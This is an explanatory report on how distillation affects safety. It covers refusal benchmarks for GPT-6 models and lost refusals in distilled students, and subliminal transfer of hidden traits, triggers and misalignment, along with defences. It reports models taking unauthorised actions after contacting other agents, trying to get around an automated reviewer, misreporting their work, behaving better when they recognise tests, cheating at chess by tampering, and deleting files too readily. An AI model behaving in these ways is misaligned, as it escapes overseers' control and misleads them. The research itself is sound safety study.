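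Refusal rates also depend on who chooses the requests. The outside organisation SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards switched on, using the BioTIER benchmark. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had designated for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The 82.9% refusal rate is well below the 99.8% on OpenAI's severe requests, even though Astra had more protection in SecureBio's test. Even with a near-perfect score on OpenAI's own test, Sol or Luna may therefore fail to refuse some requests that another organisation would want refused.

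### Staying within authorised limits

Developers also train models to stay within the task and permissions a user has given them. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model working on a task can discover a message board and use it to communicate with what appear to be other AI agents. The test records whether the model tries to communicate and whether it then takes a specified unauthorised action.

| Model | Tried to communicate | Took the unauthorised action |
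|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

These percentages cover only the runs in which the model found the board. Astra and Sol tried to communicate about equally often, but only Sol went further. Luna's two zeros could mean that it learned the limit better than Sol did, or that it explores less. Luna found the board in 76% of runs, while every other model found it in at least 96%.

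In another test, an automated reviewer denies a command and the model is supposed to accept the denial. Luna sometimes tried to get around the reviewer, though it never succeeded, while Astra and Sol never tried. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 7.3% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command. In a test of whether models respect warnings, Luna improved a great deal on its predecessor, while Sol improved only modestly. OpenAI notes that this test mainly covers low-stakes situations and leaves out controls that would plausibly stop many of the violations.

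Honesty with users improved more in Sol than in Luna. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work nearly 8 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna more than 3 times as often as GPT-6 Luna. In a test with a broken search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly 3 times as often as GPT-6 Luna. A developer couldn't predict one of these results from another, or any of them from the biology refusals.

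OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't indicate how often it occurs in normal use. To test more ordinary conditions, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol's work on 50,319 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for misbehaviour at severity 3 or higher, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Less serious flags were also rarer overall, but flags for exfiltration (moving data out of where it belongs) increased.

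A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Sol's reasoning showed signs of recognition in 4.76% of the simulated tasks and Astra's in 8.83%, so recognition could explain more of Astra's good behaviour. It doesn't seem to explain Sol's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where none of the three models showed signs of recognition, Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

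### What distillation does to refusals

Like the cyber scores, these results don't show whether Sol or Luna inherited anything from Astra. Researchers working with open models can test the same student model before and after distillation.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already had refusal training and distilled a larger model from the same family into each. The training data was about 15,000 general instructions with harmless answers. Half the loss came from matching the reference text and half from matching the teacher's probabilities. They then measured how often each student complied with harmful requests.

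The training used two formats. The chat format includes the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its reply begins, and the plain format leaves them out. All the tests used the chat format. The table gives, for each student, the benchmark on which chat-format training did the most damage.

| Student and benchmark | Before | After plain-format training | After chat-format training |
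|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Llama and Gemma became about three times as likely to comply with harmful instructions, although the training data contained no requests for help with anything dangerous. The damage was much smaller on AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions, where every student complied less than 6% of the time. As with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a student's refusals can look nearly unchanged on one set of requests and much weaker on another.

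Budathoki and colleagues also trained the students on the same text without a teacher. In the chat format, Gemma then complied with 53.2% of SORRY-Bench requests and Qwen with 31.9% of HarmBench requests, both slightly more than after distillation, but Llama complied with only 22.5% without a teacher, compared with 39.8% with one. For Gemma and Qwen, the further training seems to have caused most of the loss of refusals, with or without the teacher's probabilities.

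Training a student model on data full of refusals can also make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three open models safer. They gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained the students on its safe replies. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

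o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. After learning from it, Gemma-2-2B went from 5.0% unsafe answers to 21.6%, and Qwen3-8B from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change small enough to be chance, though it also gave fewer safe answers and more that made no sense or missed the question. The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. The judge was a little stricter than people were: on 300 sampled answers, GPT-4o called 150 unsafe and human raters 136. A difference of that size couldn't account for Gemma's fourfold increase.

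Results for the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 are more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares six of them with the corresponding Instruct models, which Alibaba and Meta had tuned as assistants. The table shows how often each model refused risky questions in Chinese and how often it gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Refused: Instruct | Refused: distilled | Harmful: Instruct | Harmful: distilled |
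|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Four of the distilled models refuse less often than their Instruct counterparts, but four also give fewer harmful answers. Both rates can fall together because a model can give a harmless answer instead of refusing. On multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, four distilled models did worse. The largest drop was in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, from 91.6% to 81.9%.

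Zhang, Lei and colleagues treat this as a comparison before and after distillation. But DeepSeek's own paper lists an Instruct model as the starting point only for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It lists the other five students as starting from models without the Instruct label, so they may never have had the refusals of the models they were compared with. For those five, a lower refusal rate could mean that distillation taught too few refusals rather than removing existing ones. The questions also cover topics such as discrimination and infringement of rights, so they are weak evidence about biology or cyberattacks.

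*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also compares distilled reasoning models with Instruct models, and likewise finds that some kinds of safety worsen while others improve. The distilled models produced toxic text in response to 20.3% of benign prompts, close to the Instruct models' 17.7%. They stereotyped about twice as often, at 10.5% against 4.9%. But in one privacy attack, they leaked information 49.7% of the time, against 96.5% for the Instruct models. Averaging these measures would hide both the increase in stereotyping and the improvement in privacy.

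### Why refusals weaken

The simplest explanation is that the training data lacked refusals. This fits the student models trained on general instructions, and perhaps those trained mostly on R1's reasoning. R1 itself may have rarely refused harmful requests. According to Zhang, Lei and colleagues, researchers at Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on it, and all 50 succeeded. But a lack of refusals can't explain why Gemma became less safe after training on o1-mini's replies to 28,000 harmful prompts.

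A more cautious teacher also does not reliably produce a student that refuses more. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of the same teacher, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They then trained separate students on each version's answers to ordinary science questions. The two groups of students showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure compliance with harmful requests. They did differ in how they weighed harm when making decisions, which belongs with the evidence on hidden traits.

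Whether a student model learns to refuse may depend more on the form of the training signal than on the teacher's own tendency to refuse. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) planted a hidden refusal behaviour in teacher models and tested whether students acquired it. The behaviour transferred only weakly when students were trained on the teacher's text, but substantially more when they were trained on its output probabilities. This supports the idea that the probabilities can carry a tendency to refuse that rarely appears in sampled answers.

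But training on the teacher's probabilities, the richer signal, is not necessarily safer than training on its text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite an anonymous study, then under review, in which distillation on probabilities damaged safety even more than distillation on text. This is compatible with the finding on the planted behaviour, because the teacher would pass that behaviour on, whereas the safety damage concerns refusals that the student may already have had. A signal strong enough to teach the student a new behaviour may also displace those refusals.

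Overwriting is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Budathoki and colleagues compared the students' refusal directions before and after distillation. A refusal direction is the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama after chat-format training, and at least 0.97 for all three after plain-format training.

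The separation between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction also shrank after chat-format training. In Gemma, it fell from 369 to 176 (in the units of the model's activations) after chat-format training, but only to 356 after plain-format training. The researchers suggest that the chat markers are closely tied to the student's learned refusals. Training the student repeatedly to give helpful answers after those markers may weaken the link between a harmful request in a chat and a refusal.

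Llama doesn't fit this account well. After plain-format training, its refusal direction was almost unchanged and its internal separation between harmful and harmless requests was slightly larger, yet its compliance on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 29.8%. A model can evidently keep much of this separation and still act on it less often.

Another result suggests that refusals are damaged most only when the teacher and student use the same format. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but when only the student used the chat format, Llama's HarmBench figure was 13.4% and Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure was 18.3%, both close to the original values. When both models used the chat format, the figures were 39.8% and 51.4%. Perhaps a student learns more from a teacher that is given the input in the same format, and so forgets more. If so, using different formats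 would protect refusals partly by making the distillation less effective.

Training on refusals can cause forgetting too. All three students of o1-mini scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Llama fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, Gemma from 60.6% to 53.0% and Qwen from 92.1% to 87.5%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues read this as evidence that narrow training had erased older abilities along with older safety behaviour. They mainly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Gemma still gave unsafe answers 19.8% of the time when they trained all its weights instead, so LoRA was not the cause.

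Lower capacity is a more limited explanation, because it fits the results for the biology jailbreaks but not the cyber ones. On the biology jailbreaks, refusals decline from Astra to Sol to Luna, and a smaller model might well be worse at recognising a disguised request. But Luna also refuses far more of the adversarial biology prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol does, despite scoring lower on all of OpenAI's biology tests for the High threshold. How a developer trains refusals can evidently matter more than general ability, even allowing for prompts that targeted older models.

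Larger students also became less safe when Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. Unsafe answers rose by 8.4 points in Llama-2-13B, 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 in Qwen3-14B. Gemma models did badly and Qwen models fairly well at both sizes, so model family seems to matter at least as much as size. But these models are all small by current standards, and a student the size of a commercial model might behave differently.

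A model can appear safe because it is unable to answer. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen3-8B's replies in Swahili were invalid, meaning they were not natural sentences or had nothing to do with the question. Training made its Swahili more coherent, although none of the training prompts were in Swahili, and unsafe answers rose as invalid ones fell. Unsafe answers could rise in the same way in biology or cybersecurity if distillation teaches a model to answer dangerous requests that it previously got wrong.

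Students may also learn to imitate a teacher's deliberation about refusing without learning to make the judgement. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's reasoning traces. On some prompts, the first sentence of its reasoning determined whether it refused, and first sentences with similar meanings led to consistently different outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that imitating traces may be one cause, since the student copies deliberation instead of learning through reward which reasoning works. This remains a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways.

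### Restoring refusals

Adding safety examples does not automatically help, but choosing them better can. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used another model to sort o1-mini's replies and found that 57.2% were simple refusals. Another 33.1% were boundary cases, which are safe replies that discuss a sensitive subject at length or carefully play along with a risky scenario. A student trained on these replies may learn to engage with such requests without learning where the teacher would stop.

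Training on the simple refusals alone reduced Llama's unsafe answers to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both below their original rates. Gemma's fell from 21.6% to 12.0%, still more than twice its original rate. The smaller data set probably also meant less training, which could account for some of the improvement. The loss of maths ability remained, with Llama scoring 61.5%, slightly lower than after training on all the replies. Leaving out the boundary cases may also remove examples in which the teacher shows how to give safe, useful help instead of refusing outright.

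Reasoning traces also need to be checked for safety before a student is trained on them. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 continued to give harmful answers. The paper traces the problem to five risky patterns in the reasoning, including a lack of safety awareness and a tendency to acknowledge a potential harm and then elaborate on it anyway. A filter that checked only the final answers would have missed these patterns.

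Deleting every trace that contained one of the patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data. The researchers therefore looked for ways to prevent the patterns while the teacher generates the traces, which they consider much more efficient than filtering afterwards. A developer that distils its own model is well placed to do this because it controls the teacher.

Changing the format of the training data preserves some refusals. When Budathoki and colleagues used the plain format for half the examples, Gemma complied with 38.9% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 51.4% when all the examples used the chat format. Llama complied with 23.1% of HarmBench requests, compared with 39.8%. Both models kept nearly all the improvement in ordinary instruction-following that training entirely in the chat format had given them. Training entirely in the plain format preserved more of Gemma's refusals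 but lost most of that improvement.

This protection depends heavily on the format in which people use the model. When tested in the plain format, the Gemma student that had trained in that format complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. A developer can enforce the chat format when it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights.

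Developers can also repair refusals after distillation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples, combining safety instructions with reasoning examples meant to protect the models' other abilities. Accuracy at recognising risky content rose by 10.72 points and the rate of harmful answers fell by 1.45. The refusal rate rose by 8.39 points according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 18.39. Performance on maths, science and coding tests did not decline significantly. This is a better outcome than the o1-mini students had, and the reasoning examples may be part of the reason.

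Supervised safety training can also backfire. It made Tang and Yen's distilled students less likely to avoid harm in simulated decisions at work. Preference optimisation made all the tested students more likely to avoid harm. This method trains the model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, so the model gets information about what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

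These results don't contradict those of Zhang, Lei and colleagues, because refusing to answer a risky question is different from choosing a safer action when a goal conflicts with human welfare. A developer that repaired refusals and then measured only refusals could miss a decline in how often the model chooses the safer action.

Preference optimisation did not remove the teacher's influence either. Students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified teacher, even after Tang and Yen gave both groups the same safety training.

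## Can unwanted behaviour pass through training data that looks harmless?

A student model can acquire a teacher's traits from text that has no visible connection with them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Tang and Yen's student models, for example, acquired their teacher's attitude to harm from answers to science questions. If this happens in commercial distillation, a developer could check every line of the training data, find nothing dangerous, and still produce a student with the teacher's unwanted traits.

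### Learning a preference from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in July 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues largely follow the same procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, and trains on the remaining lists. Finally, they ask the student to name its favourite animal.

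Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists and asked it the question in 50 wordings, 100 times each. With a teacher that favoured wolves, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when the student was trained and tested under its default standing instruction, which calls it Qwen. Under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that cats were named in 57% to 80% of answers after training on a million lists.

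The instruction evidently changes which numbers the teacher picks. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher began a list with each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia-160M, a very small language model, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B. More of the signal in OLMo-1B must therefore be in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt. A person reading the lists would be unlikely to notice either kind of signal.

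### A misaligned teacher

A liking for cats is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which give harmful answers their developers would not want. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students inherited the misalignment from the teachers' numbers, code and reasoning traces.

Askin and colleagues ran their own version with ordinary language. They made teachers by training Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Each teacher then answered harmless prompts on many other subjects, and a separate model removed any answer that looked misaligned or incoherent. The students started from the original Llama. The table shows how often the students gave coherent but misaligned answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%.

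| What the student learned from | Broad harmless prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The maths results are lower even though those students saw about six times as many examples in each pass through the data. They are also better evidence of a hidden signal, because a maths solution has much less room than an answer about sport or money for slightly bad advice that a filter misses. In a further test, students trained on the data set's own correct solutions, with the teacher supplying only its probabilities, and misalignment still reached 21.8%. Maths training itself probably didn't cause the misalignment, because well-behaved teachers reduced misalignment in already misaligned students on every kind of data.

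### Why a copy of the teacher's starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The student then takes one small training step to make its output on some input more like the teacher's. Let J be the table of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on each output for that input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, the student's step is

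s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive step size. To compare the directions of the two changes, take their dot product:

d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If d was a step that increased the teacher's preference for cats, the student's step can't reduce the student's preference for them, up to errors that vanish as the steps shrink. The argument doesn't depend on what the input is about.

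The theorem rules out movement away from the teacher but doesn't guarantee movement towards it, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the teacher's weights change by (3, 1) in some small unit, and the student trains on an input whose single output depends on the weights as (1, −1). The outputs differ by 3 − 1 = 2, so the student moves in proportion to (2, −2). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is 6 − 2 = 4, which is still positive. On an input whose output depends on the weights as (1, −3), the outputs agree exactly, so the student learns nothing.

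*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a small image classifier. They gave the network extra outputs that had no role in recognising digits. They trained the teacher to read digits, then trained the student only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student acquired some of the teacher's ability without having seen a digit, because the extra outputs depended on many of the same weights used to recognise digits.

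Real distillation breaks most of the theorem's assumptions. It takes thousands of steps, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee gradient alignment after the first step. The teacher may also have moved far from its starting weights. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a larger move at first gives the student a clearer signal but can reduce the share of the teacher's change that the student recovers. Filtering also means that the student no longer trains on a fair sample of the teacher's outputs. The theorem therefore makes subliminal learning unsurprising between copies of one model, but it can't predict how strong the effect will be.

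The guarantee no longer holds if the student and teacher start from different weights. Most of the difference between their outputs is then unrelated to the teacher's trait, so a training step that reduces that difference could move the student toward the trait, away from it, or neither.

### What happens between different models

The early experiments matched this reasoning. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got similar results when they trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on the Qwen model's answers to unrelated instructions. Nemotron scored 9.5% on letter counting after this training, no better than its 9.8% before.

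Later work found exceptions. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama student never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training on a Qwen teacher's numbers, but did so in a few per cent of its answers afterwards. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of small students and counted those that showed a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Preferences also passed between Pythia models of different sizes, both from larger to smaller and from smaller to larger.

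Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a Llama model on chat answers and maths solutions from a Qwen teacher that favoured a particular animal. Although they had removed every answer that mentioned the animal or related words, the student named it 34% of the time. They suspect that a simple trait like this transfers more easily than a complicated one, and that the student may have learned to produce the word rather than to favour the animal.

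The same researchers got a different result with 14 complicated habits that others had trained Llama 70B models to have and hide. When asked directly, students with the same 70-billion-parameter base revealed the habit in up to 65% of answers on average. The figure was 63% for a student that shared the pretraining but not the later training, and 18% for a Llama with 8 billion parameters. Different starting weights would explain the drop, but the smaller model may also have been worse at describing what it had learned.

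A smaller sibling has fewer or narrower layers than the stronger model, so the two can't have started from identical weights. Judging by the number experiments, transfer between them would usually be weak. But developers sometimes start a student from weights derived from the teacher, for instance by cutting the larger network down, which brings the pair closer to the theorem's assumptions. Two siblings of the same size may also come from one pretrained model. Outsiders can't tell which case applies to Astra, Sol and Luna.

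### Skills and hidden triggers

Preferences might be a special case because a one-line instruction can easily produce them. Dubiński and colleagues tested traits that are harder to produce, using a teacher and student built on the same Qwen model. A student of the letter-counting teacher improved from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on ordinary answers from which the researchers had removed anything about spelling or counting. A control student, trained on the untouched model's answers in a similar set-up, stayed at 26.6%. A skill can therefore pass through unrelated text, although the Nemotron result suggests that a student from another model family would gain nothing.

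They also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where an agent can win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on this teacher's probabilities for lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The original model did so in 10.9%, and control students in at most 7.3%.

Some traits appear only under certain conditions, so testing can easily miss them. Dubiński and colleagues used one teacher model that answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its student models, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for others. When the students learned from the numbers the teacher wrote instead of its probabilities, the effect needed 50 times as much data and peaked at 17.0%.

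### An agent that deletes too readily

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a potentially damaging habit could pass from one model to another through harmless-looking data. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks where deleting a file or closing an account was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing records or producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "delete", "remove", "wipe", "clean" and "trash", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

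The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the student could delete something or choose a milder action such as archiving it. In another version, the student could look up information before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

Two control students separate the effect of the teacher's bias from the general effects of this kind of training. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of the destructive ones.

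| Student | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, actions carried out | Runs ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control: random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control: reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The 16.4% for the first control shows that part of the increase in the plan-only test comes from the style of the training data. The teachers wrote terse plans that immediately committed to one action, and a student that copies this style will sometimes commit to a destructive action. When the students could investigate first, both controls fell back to near the original model's rate on first choices, but the deleting teacher's student did not. The 20-point gap between that student and the reversible-action control is the best estimate of what the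 teacher's bias contributed.

This estimate is uncertain. In the plan-only test, three training runs with different random seeds gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. An earlier evaluation on only 20 tasks showed larger effects. On a more realistic benchmark of command-line tasks, the student set file permissions to their most open value on 2 of 26 tasks, which could easily be chance. The student also mostly obeyed explicit orders not to destroy anything, so the training changed its default behaviour.

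Dang and colleagues had another model check the filtered plans for destructive intent. It flagged 1 of 1,200, and removing that plan did not reduce the transfer. The researchers suggest that the keyword filter may have created part of the signal. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so which tasks survived could itself reflect the bias. Heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation, because larger models lost little data to the filter and their students still became more destructive.

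The behaviour also passed between models of different sizes. In the plan-only test, the 8-billion-parameter teacher raised the rate of destructive choices in a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 3.6% to 16.6%, although one of the Llama's three runs showed none. A Qwen student's rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. Both increases were smaller than the increase in the copy of the teacher, and part of each may come from the style of the plans.

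### Does the effect depend on the training method?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Leaving out the system prompt used in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud...") also weakened the effect, reducing the share of answers in which one student model named the wolf from 50.4% to 12.9%.

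*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise finds no effect from full training in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo produced the effect with full training, but in the tiny Pythia-160M. Their strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after so much training that the student's general language ability declined. LoRA is therefore not necessary, but nobody has shown that the effect is strong without it in a model of useful size.

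The evidence on harmful traits has a serious limitation, because Askin, Dang, Dubiński and their colleagues all trained their students with LoRA. A developer that builds a smaller version of a model from scratch would normally train all its weights, and might see much less transfer. But commercial distillation uses far more data than these experiments did. It also often trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, which made transfer stronger in several of the experiments.

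### Defences

Reading the data more carefully is unlikely to be enough, since number lists contain nothing to find. Rewriting the data helps more, but can reduce the student's accuracy. When Prasanna and colleagues had the student's original model paraphrase the teacher's answers in full, the animal preference fell from 34% to 5%, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 77% to 53% because the paraphrases lost much of the reasoning. Paraphrasing only the prompts left maths accuracy intact and reduced the preference to 22%. Earlier studies cited in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits can survive even faithful paraphrases.

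Another defence, inoculation prompting, instructs the student to show the unwanted trait during training. Developers then remove the instruction, hoping that the student has learned to show the trait only when instructed. In Prasanna and colleagues' tests, this worked well only when the instruction named the right animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) criticises existing preventive methods in general for requiring developers to know the trait in advance.

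The most promising result came from a method that doesn't require such knowledge. Prasanna and colleagues trained one student on 16,000 different examples once each, and another on 1,000 examples 16 times each. The second student named the animal only 2% of the time and was just as good at maths. They don't know why, but suggest that a student that sees the same examples repeatedly memorises their wording instead of absorbing the faint pattern behind them. Repetition may not reduce transfer in every setup, though. When Tang, Anand and Paulo had the student write the text and the teacher supply probabilities, a few hundred texts used repeatedly gave about 90% of the transfer from 20,000.

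Diluting the data is also unreliable. Replacing up to a fifth of the teacher's examples with trusted ones reduced the animal preference, but the student also learned less maths. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), dilution made the problem worse. The teacher was misaligned only when the user's name was Michael. A student trained only on number lists from prompts with that name gave few misaligned answers. Students whose data also contained clean lists learned to give misaligned answers to Michael, but almost never gave them to anyone else.

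### The case for leaving bad dispositions behind

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* argues that distillation could make a model safer. A strong model may develop bad dispositions because of how it acquired its skills, for example if it learned programming by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating often earned the reward. The developer couldn't simply leave those tasks out, because the model also learned useful things from them. But once the strong model is trained, the developer can choose tasks where it shows its skill without cheating, collect its work on them, and discard any cheating that remains. A weaker, trusted model trained on this work might gain the skill without exposure to whatever caused the bad disposition.

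Redwood rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising and lists ways they could fail. Bad behaviour in the data may be too subtle for the filters. Training any sufficiently capable model might produce the same disposition again. Or the outputs may contain so much information about the teacher that the student develops a similar internal structure, even though no single output is bad. This last failure is close to subliminal learning.

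The transfer of hidden traits is a particular problem for one of Redwood's main examples, in which the developer distils the skills from reinforcement learning back into the teacher's own base model. This takes little training, but hidden traits transfer best when teacher and student share starting weights, as they do here. A student with a different starting point would be more likely to lose an unwanted disposition, but would need more training.

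The experiments partly support the argument. Prasanna and colleagues kept the gain in maths while almost eliminating the animal preference, though maths data alone had transferred little of that preference. In Askin and colleagues' study, switching from broad prompts to maths cut misalignment by more than half, but it remained well above the original model's 6.7%. Choosing narrow tasks with checkable answers therefore seems to reduce transfer but not eliminate it.

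However, an animal preference induced by an instruction is a poor substitute for a disposition acquired through long training. Prasanna and colleagues wanted to use misaligned teachers, but the ones they made had become too bad at maths to teach it. Askin and colleagues also cite work on a commercial-style training pipeline in which removing every instance of cheating from the data did not remove the resulting misalignment. That case is close to Redwood's own example, and it suggests that filtering out the visible cheating is not enough.

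### What would settle the question

The two views predict different results when a developer distils a capable but badly behaved teacher on selected, filtered tasks. If Redwood's hope is right, the student gains the skill but behaves no worse than a student of a well-behaved teacher. If subliminal learning is strong in practice, it behaves worse, even though both students' training data pass inspection.

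A convincing test would need a teacher whose bad disposition came from training rather than an instruction, and a clean teacher of similar skill. Both would do the same tasks in the same style to produce training data for students that share the teachers' starting weights and for smaller students that don't. The experimenter would train all the students' weights at roughly commercial scale, and measure skill and behaviour throughout. Comparing the students only with their untrained versions would not be enough, because harmless training can itself weaken refusals, and terse plans alone raised the deletion rate in Dang and colleagues' controls.

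The test would also need many repetitions. The three runs that averaged 35.5% in the deletion experiment had a standard deviation of 25.6 points, which gives a standard error of about 15. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 26 runs, which is feasible for a model with 8 billion parameters but not for a large commercial one. A developer would therefore probably have to run the full comparison on small models and check the finished sibling directly, on ambiguous tasks where the teacher is known to behave badly.

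## Can a dangerous capability be left out of the smaller model?

A jailbreak can't extract a skill that the model doesn't have. A developer can try to limit a dangerous skill during training, filter the relevant knowledge out of the training data, or make a finished model unlearn it. Anthropic has experimented with the first approach for cyberattack skills. Judging by its models' scores, these skills seem hard to keep out of a model that programs well. Researchers have had more success keeping knowledge of biological threats out of small experimental models.

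### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, but decided against a general release. In the system card, Anthropic attributes this to a "large increase in capabilities". It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work and planned to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first.

The first of these was Claude Opus 4.7, released about a week later. In the announcement, Anthropic says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means limiting them while other abilities improve. Anthropic doesn't describe the method there or say how much difference it made.

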